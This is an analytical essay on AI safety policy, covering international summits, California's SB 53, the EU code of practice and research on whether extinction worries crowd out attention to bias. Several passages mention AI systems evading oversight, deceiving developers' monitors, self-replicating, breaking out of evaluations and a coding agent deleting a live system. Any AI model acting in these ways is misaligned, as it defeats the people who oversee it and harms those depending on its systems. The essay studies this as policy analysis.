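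The guest list may have contributed to this ranking. According to Frank, most of the civil society organisations in town for the summit met separately at the British Library because they had not been invited to Bletchley Park.

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The signatories wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" alongside intentional misuse. They did not use the words "existential", "extinction" or "loss of control". They mentioned "bias mitigation" once, in a list that also included privacy and fairness, and called everything on the list critically important, but the agenda at the end of the declaration focuses on frontier risk.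 One result of that agenda was a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio.

Two Oxford scholars disagreed about how broadly the summit had defined safety. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt complained that the definition was narrow, centred on long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. John Tasioulas thought the declaration had stretched the word to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The declaration's opening paragraphs support Tasioulas's reading, while its agenda supports Mittelstadt's.

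### Martin's three camps

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and noticed a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" throughout the discussions. He sorted the participants into three camps in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*.

The doomers fear that AI could cause human extinction. Martin takes their case from Stuart Russell, who argues that people are, for the first time, deliberately trying to create something cleverer than themselves and will probably succeed. The optimists like the technology and expect its downsides to be fairly mild. Meta sent two of them, Yann LeCun and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg.

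Martin belongs to the third camp, which he calls the securo-pragmatists. They see AI as a set of useful technologies that create separate problems. Some, such as disinformation and biased public services, have arrived, and others, such as easier access to bioweapons, are on the way. Managing job losses has little in common with fighting disinformation or keeping people in charge of military AI, so in this view there is "no single such thing as AI safety". Martin wants developers to make systems secure by design and the law to hold them liable if they don't.

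These camps overlap more than their names suggest, because someone can expect AI to do a lot of good and also think it might do a lot of harm. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who called the summit, said he was "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and raised the possibility of human extinction in the same speech.

To support his position, Martin recalls that a decade or two earlier, governments had warned of a "Cyber 9/11" or a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". They did so in good faith, he writes, but the threat turned out to be close to non-existent. Meanwhile, they paid less attention to basic software flaws that let attackers steal data and disrupt public services every day. He worries that talk of extinction will distract governments in the same way. He also concedes that even "the wildest optimist" would accept some monitoring of existential risk, so the practical dispute is about how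 to divide limited effort.

A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) had given one answer to this in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He said that however unlikely the extreme risks were, their consequences would be incredibly serious, and that leaders have a duty to act when so many of the biggest developers are themselves warning about them. This repeats the insurance argument from Puerto Rico. It is a good reason to spend something on the risk, but it gives no basis for deciding how much, and governments could have used it just as easily to justify their preparations for a cyber 9/11.

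Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which summarises the study by Stix and colleagues, offers a better reply. It argues that the absence of a disaster so far does not show that AI is safe, because every increase in a system's abilities or access changes the risk and amounts to another "roll of the dice". Martin's comparison also depends on the record of one threat over one period. Experts warned for years about a pandemic, which is also a rare disaster, and one came. Cyberattacks are carried out by people, whose abilities governments could roughly judge, whereas Russell worries about systems more capable than any attacker so far.

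Martin's point about attention still holds despite this reply, because officials who spend time on extinction have less time for fraud. Researchers have since tried to measure whether the subject does crowd out attention to other harms. His remedy also looks more useful to the worried side than he suggested. When an agent breaks out of an evaluation and into someone else's computers, computer security and human control have both failed, and better-secured systems would help with both problems.

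### Sunak and Harris

In his speech, Sunak listed loss of control last, after chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime. He said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could "lose control of AI completely". He quoted a statement by AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, then immediately told his audience that nobody needed to lose sleep over it. Martin, who admired the summit, thought this was the only weak point in the prime minister's message.

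The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, spoke at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) gave two examples of threats to the existence of humanity, AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-formulated bioweapons. Both involve people misusing AI, and she never mentioned people losing control of it. She also described threats that "to many people, also feel existential". If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and about a democracy flooded with disinformation.

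Her questions, like the summary from Schaake's roundtable, change whose existence is at stake. They support her proposal to include present harms in the definition of AI safety. Sunak could have agreed with all of them, because they don't address whether loss of control is likely.

The two leaders differed more clearly over regulation. Although Sunak had raised the most extreme risk, he said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Harris called voluntary commitments an initial step and said some technology companies put profit first when governments don't oversee them. That week the Biden administration had announced that AI developers would have to submit the results of safety tests to the government. Ana Valdivia, one of the University of Oxford commentators, thought the summit's own roundtable summaries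 were a reason to pass the British legislation that Sunak considered premature.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the series' most precise language on control. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that severe risks could come from a system's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by circumventing safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating and adapting itself without human approval. A laboratory can test for each of these behaviours, but testing for "issues of control" is hard. The ministers also agreed to identify thresholds at which risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the following summit in France.

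According to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join this agreement. China did support the vaguer text, though this doesn't prove that the more precise wording kept it out of this one. eNCA's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* reports that 16 companies promised to share how they assess risks, including which risks they consider intolerable. They also promised not to deploy a system if they could not keep its risks within those limits.

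The joint statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, contains nothing about loss of control or the promised thresholds. Its signatories praised the earlier summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they pledged to keep addressing were those to "information integrity".

France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries to the Paris summit, and announced €109 billion of investment there. Laura Caroli, in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, describes a shift in focus from AI safety to AI adoption. Experts still discussed loss of control, but at side events. She reports that many of the companies that made commitments in Seoul had kept them, but none presented its safety framework on the main stage.

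About 60 countries and regional bodies, including China, signed the statement. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough on national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. DW (2025) reported that Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit about "excessive regulation".

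Loss of control received less attention at the Paris summit, but bias did not receive more. The signatories called for AI that respects human rights and narrows inequalities, but the words "bias" and "discrimination" are missing from their statement too. Most of the statement is about access, investment, energy and jobs. This is evidence against the view that loss of control and present harms simply compete for attention, which critics of Bletchley tended to assume.

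The New Delhi summit in February 2026 continued in this direction. According to Time (2026), the summits began as a place for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed a declaration with no concrete commitments. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) lists themes including skills, access, science and economic growth, and the closest to safety is "trustworthiness". Leading AI companies separately signed two voluntary commitments, according to Fortune (2026).

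This time the United States signed. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* that American support showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". It may also simply be that 86 governments will agree on less than 28 would. France and India also had different aims from Britain, and both wanted investment.

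### The UK institute drops bias and keeps control

At Bletchley, Sunak had launched a government AI Safety Institute, which he said would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, a new Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

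The institute's new name dropped the word "safety", but on loss of control the change was closer to strengthening the Bletchley agenda than to another retreat from it. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle named research into how AI could undermine human control as part of the institute's work, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. He said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and that he could already see "glimmers of AI agents" acting of their own accord. Only 15 months earlier, Teo's group had called AI relatively easy to control.

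The institute dropped discrimination as a subject. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, including one that funds technical remedies for discrimination. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address such harms meaningfully. Kyle insisted that the government institute's work "won't change". If that is true, bias can't have been a large part of the work before, despite Sunak's promises.

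In July 2026 the UK government announced in *Machinery of Government changes* that it was dividing up the functions of Kyle's department and moving the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

### Loss of control in California's law and the EU code

While the summits moved on to other subjects, two sets of rules addressed loss of control. The first was California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), lists loss of control among the catastrophic risks that might come from "malicious uses and malfunctions". Congress was still considering federal bills in late 2026.

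The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and if the incident involves a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
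- committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The $1 billion figure is close to the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues set for loss of control. Discrimination is not on the list, and it probably could not meet the threshold of physical harm or property damage.

Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks. The plan must cover models they use only internally, including the risk that such a model evades their oversight. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If they see an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception also counts if a model uses it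 to defeat its developer's monitoring, it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The state would probably never receive a report about the retailer's runaway agent in the invented incident. The incident cost $50,000 and injured nobody, so the developer would have to report it only if the agent had deceived the developer in the way the law describes. LeCun expected engineers to make AI safe by learning from failures that people survive, but those are the failures the reporting rule is most likely to exclude. The public will learn even less than the state, since CalMatters (2025) notes that nobody can obtain the reports through public records requests and that the first state summary is due in 2027. Any summary will be anonymous and will combine the cases.

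The second set of rules is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four "specified" risks, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Before every major release, signatories therefore have to examine loss of control, a risk that an earlier roundtable could not rule out.

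Discrimination comes under a different heading. According to the *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch AI policy group, the code's Appendix 1.4 lists the four specified risks, and Appendix 1.1 names broader types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to society. Discrimination belongs in the broader list because non-discrimination is a fundamental right in the EU. A provider has to consider whether its model creates a risk of that type, but may conclude that it does not. It has to assess loss of control in any case, because that is one of the four specified risks. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that early drafts also had infringements of fundamental rights on the specified list.

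This ranking partly reflects the code's purpose. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that its safety chapter applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. Much discrimination arises in particular systems, such as a tool for sorting job applications, and the AI Act has separate rules for those. Still, the drafters had a choice about the ranking, and they changed their minds. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) names Bengio and Schaake among the three chairs who drafted the safety chapter. Schaake's roundtable at Bletchley had called AI's effects on rights and equality an existential threat.

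## The Bielefeld workshop and the charge that the topic distracts from bias

Researchers met in Bielefeld, Germany, from 24 to 26 September 2025 to work out why experts disagree about which AI risks matter. Bielefeld University's Centre for Interdisciplinary Research (ZiF) hosted the workshop, two months after the EU's code of practice ranked loss of control above discrimination. In its announcement, *AI Risk and Safety Landscape*, the centre noted "fierce disagreement about which risks should be considered".

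The participants came from computer science, philosophy, neuroscience, mathematics and social science. Koch, Paaßen and Herbert write in *The AI Risk and Safety Landscape* that the aim was to map the risks and the proposed safeguards, and to identify the "specific uncertainties and differing assumptions" that explain the disagreement. The workshop covered present harms such as discrimination and privacy violations, and possible catastrophes such as a future AI system hijacking critical infrastructure. Like a chair's summary, the report does not record how many participants held each view.

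### Two opposite mistakes about AI

The main finding was that scientists disagree even about what current AI systems can do. Koch and colleagues suggest this is partly because different researchers worry about opposite mistakes.

Some worry that people overestimate AI, and they look for harm from over-reliance, as when a company replaces its staff with a system that can't do the work. If the work is choosing whom to hire, the harm is likely to include discrimination. Others worry that people underestimate AI, and they look for harm, especially catastrophic harm, from abilities that nobody prepared for.

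People can both overestimate and underestimate the same AI system. The AWS engineers whose coding agent deleted a live system, for example, seem to have overestimated the agent's judgement and underestimated how drastically it would act. An unreliable system may therefore still be harmful, and a powerful one may still judge job applicants unfairly.

Participants did agree that most risks depend on how people use a system as well as on the technology. Automated discrimination, for example, becomes a risk when organisations use AI for important decisions in hiring, medicine or education. They also agreed that consciousness has little to do with how dangerous an AI system is, which fits the argument for instrumental convergence.

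Some participants doubted that alignment research could ever remove all the risk, because even a mathematical proof of safety might not cover hacking or a rare situation.

The most surprising agreement was about scaling. Koch and colleagues report that making AI models massively larger now "appears inadvisable" from the standpoint of both present harms and catastrophe. They suggest research into smaller models for specific purposes, at least until there are convincing safeguards. This goes further than Josephine Teo's roundtable at Bletchley, which mentioned a possible pause in only some aspects of development.

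Smaller models would probably do more to prevent catastrophe than to prevent bias. COMPAS, a program US courts have used to score how likely offenders are to reoffend, has a single purpose and is far simpler than a language model, but it became a standard example of algorithmic discrimination after the news organisation ProPublica investigated it in 2016.

### The Warwick workshop on AI controversies

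COMPAS was one of five cases at an earlier workshop, which the Shaping AI project at the University of Warwick held in London on 10 March 2023. Shaping AI's *Shifting AI controversies* (2023) describes how about 35 British experts from science, government, industry, activism and the arts worked through dossiers on disputes from the previous decade. In small groups, they judged how serious the issue in each dispute was, who had taken part and who was responsible for the problem.

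The other four cases were DeepMind's access to NHS patient data, a neural network that supposedly predicted sexual orientation from photographs, the dangers of large language models, and whether machine learning could lead to general intelligence. All five cases involved worries about the technology industry's growing power, but none was mainly about losing control of AI. The group that studied COMPAS noted that engineers may see bias as a minor fault that a better model or more data could fix, when it also reflects inequality in American society.

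The organisers had chosen these cases after consulting experts on AI and society in 2021, so the absence of loss of control does not show that AI researchers in general dismissed it. But it helps explain why some of those experts resented how the debate then changed. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development, and the Warwick team complained in April that "a relatively narrow range of industry voices" now dominated the debate. The team thought the media and policymakers were making too little use of a decade of more varied expertise.

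### The distraction argument

Others used this complaint to argue that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of Nature, who urged people in 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The present harms they list are wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They argue that corporate laboratories publish poor research that serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

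The argument starts from the fact that regulators, researchers and the public have limited time and money. An essay in Noema warns that concern about extinction could draw them away from surveillance and disinformation.

Proponents of this charge add that companies benefit from the attention to existential risk. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that existential risk does not threaten a company's business model, because profits continue if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. A company can also look responsible by funding safety research while it avoids answering for the harm it does now.

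The last part of the argument is that the people whom present systems harm, who are often poor or belong to minorities, have little say in debates about the distant future. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends this objection to the global South and accuses wealthy countries of trying to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

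Loi and colleagues also object to the arithmetic behind some of the concern. If someone multiplies even a 1% risk of extinction by almost endless future generations, no present harm can outweigh it. They are right that this would make discussion of priorities pointless. But the case for concern does not depend on counting future generations. Among the 8 billion people alive today, a 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.001% risk means 80,000.

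Someone who accepts the 1% figure won't regard the subject as a distraction, but someone who thinks the risk is negligible may regard any time spent on it as wasted. Calling the subject a distraction therefore partly assumes an answer to the disputed question of how probable the risk is. It is easier to investigate whether the subject has taken public attention, research money or legislation away from present harms, and the answer may differ for each.

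### Public attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on public attention. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, with each sample balanced for gender and political ideology. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

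Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should rate these harms lower than the control group does.

| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
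|---|---|---|---|
| Date (2024) | 1 February | 21 May | 13 June |
| Participants | 3,000 (US) | 3,000 (half US, half UK) | 4,800 (US) |
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (scale of 1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 effect supports the distraction argument. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third study. The only effect in the table that clearly passed the threshold was the +0.18, which is in the opposite direction. The headlines did raise participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still thought immediate harms more likely.

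These results count against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias. They are less informative about whether the two topics compete for limited attention, because a participant could give every harm a 9. In real life, an article about extinction may take the place of one about wrongful arrests, but the control group read no articles, so comparing the two groups can't measure the effect of missing the second article. Reading five headlines in one sitting also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

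Koch and colleagues say that, according to media studies, public discussion of AI risk focuses mostly on economic matters such as job losses, at the expense of other risks, especially those to marginalised groups. If so, bias has been losing attention mainly to economic concerns rather than to the risk of extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi studied individual members of the public, not foundations or legislatures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points this out, and concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's study leaves open whether the subject affects funding, regulation and the choice of experts. For example, a legislator may hear about extinction from a lobbyist and never see what voters think.

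### Research funding

To support their claim about money, Loi and colleagues cite one figure, the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 forecasting experiment, has directed to AI safety research. This figure does not show that the topic distracts from bias unless we also know where the money would otherwise have gone. A foundation that gives money because it fears extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics rather than on studying bias.

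Counts of published papers are an indirect check on this charge. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined papers from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Based on keywords, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609 were mixed. Research on ethics, which includes bias, has clearly not disappeared. But "safety" in this count includes ordinary work on making systems reliable and secure, and the count leaves out preprints, where many safety researchers publish.

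They also found that 83% of collaborations were between members of the same camp. The division is less strict than this suggests, because about half the authors with at least two papers had used both kinds of keyword.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and had a language model judge how each paper dealt with the other field. By its judgment, 95.4% of the papers did not engage with the other field in any depth. Only 32 rejected the other side's approach outright, so the public quarrel hardly appears in the research. Most of those 32 came from ethics. Some argued that worries about loss of control assume AI works better than it does, the same concern about overestimation that was raised at Bielefeld.

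If few researchers move between the fields, funding one probably doesn't draw many people away from the other. The two could still compete for the same government grants. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, though they suspect it may be a main cause of the hostility. The claim about money is therefore neither proven nor refuted.

### Lawmaking

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, argue that the subject is already shaping policy. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in a 2023 speech to the European Parliament. They also cite California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have regulated catastrophic risks. The governor vetoed it in 2024 and, around the same time, signed several other bills on deepfakes and other present problems.

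In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) cite those signatures, among other evidence, in reply to the distraction argument. They break the argument into premises and find most of them unsupported. They note that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, and argue that ChatGPT explains the surge of investment in AI better than talk of extinction does. They also doubt that companies would try to avoid regulation by frightening legislators. One of the paper's contributors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check these examples themselves.

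*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture than examples from either side because it covers 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. The researchers used a language model to classify which risks each document mentioned and whether it set out detailed measures.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of these with detailed measures |
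|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 33% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 43% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 25% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 26% |

Discrimination appears more than twice as often as AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to active loss of control, and more of the documents that mention discrimination discuss it in detail. "Dangerous capabilities" appears even more often than discrimination, but that category could concern misuse as much as loss of control. The count includes proposals that never became law and leaves out general laws against discrimination, which also apply when an employer uses AI. It covers the six years as a whole, so it can't show whether interest in bias fell as interest in extinction rose.

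The distraction argument is stronger when applied to particular institutions. The British institute and the drafters of the EU's code both had limited time and ranked loss of control above bias. But other rules or programmes dealt with discrimination, so one institution giving bias a lower priority did not mean that governments had abandoned it.

### The worries of 4,260 researchers

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI researchers share the priorities of the public debate. In June and July 2024, they emailed about 100,000 people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. They asked respondents to answer "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and sorted 3,718 answers by hand.

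Only 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues call the low figure a "corrective" to the focus on speculative dangers in AI safety.

Only 3.4% of respondents named existential risk, which corrects the impression that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. But bias was only slightly higher, at 4.5%, and "alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0%. If 3.4% meant that researchers dismissed existential risk, 4.5% would mean that they dismissed bias too. The bias figure also depends on who answered, since about 8% of women named it, compared with 4% of men, and 81% of the respondents were men. With equal numbers of each, it would have been about 6%.

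The 3.4% is the share of people who named human extinction from AI as their top worry, and it does not show how likely they or anyone else thought extinction was. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction might still name misinformation, because it is already happening. Another who puts the chance at 0.1% might name extinction, because nothing could be worse. The figure is therefore compatible with the AI Impacts survey, in which a far larger share of researchers saw a substantial chance of catastrophe.

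People's concern about a risk can also differ from its rated severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, over-reliance ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity.

O'Donovan and colleagues think surveys like the AI Impacts one are misleading because they hide researchers' uncertainty and treat them as if they had special knowledge of the future. This is a reasonable criticism, but the open question is limited too, because it doesn't show what the other 96.6% think about extinction.

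The answers support the explanation from Bielefeld that people's views of AI's abilities affect which risks they find urgent. About 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. For hype, the figures were 2% and 10%.

The team also compared researchers with the British public, using a government survey from 2023. Among the public, 28% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of researchers. But when choosing from a list of possible harms, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers answered before companies widely used AI agents, so their priorities may have changed since. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, so those who replied may not have been typical.

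### Accountability for both kinds of harm

Two-thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for the systems' real-world effects. Several writers have built on this idea and treat both bias and loss of control as failures of accountability.

Loi and colleagues start from present harms. They want governments to assess how AI affects people's rights and to involve those people in decisions, which would also build institutions that can handle later dangers. In one scenario they describe, neglecting present harms could end in disaster because human rights violations weaken democracy, countries then fail to cooperate, and nobody can deal with an existential threat. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also argues that present harms can make existential risks worse. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes an estimate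 of how often such a chain of events would end in catastrophe.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether researchers could measure today's bias and a future loss of control on one scale, by how much power people lose. McKee's view that control depends on having someone who can refuse suggests how this might work. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring program may have nobody to appeal to, and there may be nobody at a company who can stop an AI agent that has escaped.

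An essay in TIME proposes independent audits for both problems. Auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and they might also catch systems that undermine human control. The same legal right to inspect a company's models would allow both kinds of audit, but the tests would differ. An auditor can find bias by comparing a system's error rates for different groups, but a system that resists control might behave well while the auditor is watching.

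Liability works better for bias than for permanent loss of control. A court can order an employer to compensate the applicants it rejected, but no payment would restore control of a system that nobody can stop, so the rules for that risk have to apply before release. Safeguards can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups. Companies held accountable for both harms would still have to decide which one to accept.

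## The MIT survey that ranked 24 AI risks

The survey of 4,260 researchers covered what worried them most, but not how likely they thought it was. In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to estimate the probabilities of 24 AI risks, from discrimination to misalignment. Their Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came out in June 2026. Loss of control is not one of the 24 risks, but parts of it fall under several of them, so its place in the ranking depends on which ones a reader counts.

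### Who answered and what they rated

The researchers invited 826 people found through conferences, publications and recommendations, and 163 completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design.

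The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. In the later rounds, the form came with their earlier answers filled in, so experts who left a figure unchanged may have still believed it or may just have been rushing.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030.

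| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

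The scale covered eight other kinds of harm, including harm to privacy, equal treatment and democracy. MIT FutureTech, which led the study, told experts that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they should use the highest level that applied. An outcome therefore counted as a catastrophe if it reached any one of the ten thresholds.

Experts did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

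The next table gives the average chance of catastrophe, with 95% confidence intervals where the study's text has them.

| Risk | Experts | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
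| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |
| Loss of human agency | 127 | – | 5% to 10% |
| Discrimination | 100 | – | 5% to 10% |

The misalignment figure is approximate because the text reports only that mitigation lowered it by 8 percentage points, to 9%. The business-as-usual figures for loss of agency and discrimination appear only in the study's charts. With mitigation, both of these risks must lie between 5% and 10%, because no risk fell below 5% and only five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

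### Where loss of control went

Misalignment is the closest match to active loss of control. The study defines it as AI that acts against human goals or values, perhaps by deceiving people, seeking power or copying itself. But the definition also covers much smaller failures. One expert's example was a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database, a failure that Stix and colleagues would call a deviation.

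"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities that could help an AI system cause mass harm, such as deception, hacking, weapons design and self-copying. The harm can come from a misaligned system, an accident or a malicious person, so this row mixes loss of control with misuse. The researchers tried to separate it from "weapons and cyberattacks" by limiting that category to harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon. They admit that the two overlap and that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

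The experts' comments suggest that many had misuse in mind. One wrote that dangerous capabilities had already caused severe harm because AI-enhanced drones, which soldiers use deliberately, had killed or injured people in the war in Ukraine.

Passive loss of control comes under "loss of human agency", which includes handing key decisions to AI, feeling disempowered and becoming worse at thinking. One expert gave this category a 10% chance of catastrophe because of gradual disempowerment. Another gave it a 10% chance of severe harm, mainly because people who rely on chatbots for emotional support might kill themselves, which is a serious concern but not about loss of control.

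Some experts used the phrase "loss of control" when writing about other risks in the survey. One raised it under "multi-agent risks" and feared many coordinating systems more than a single very capable one. Another mentioned it under "governance failure", which is a possible cause of loss of control rather than a separate harm.

### How the sorting changes the rank

The ranking of loss of control depends on which of the survey's 24 risks is used to represent it. Dangerous capabilities is the most likely of the 24 to cause a catastrophe. Misalignment has about a 17% chance of causing one, close to the figures for power centralisation and for environmental harm, which the trade publication PPC Land also puts at 17%. Loss of agency is not among the five risks that stay above 10% with mitigation.

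Combining the rows doesn't settle the matter, because nobody asked the experts how much the rows overlap. Suppose one forecaster held the panel's average views and thought that a third of the risk from dangerous capabilities, or about 7%, involved no human misuse. If those catastrophes were all already counted under misalignment, the combined risk would be 17%. If none were, it would be 24%, higher than any row in the study. But some misalignment catastrophes might be expensive failures that people stop. If half of them were, and the 7% overlapped completely with the other half, the risk of loss of control would be 8.5%, near the bottom of the list.

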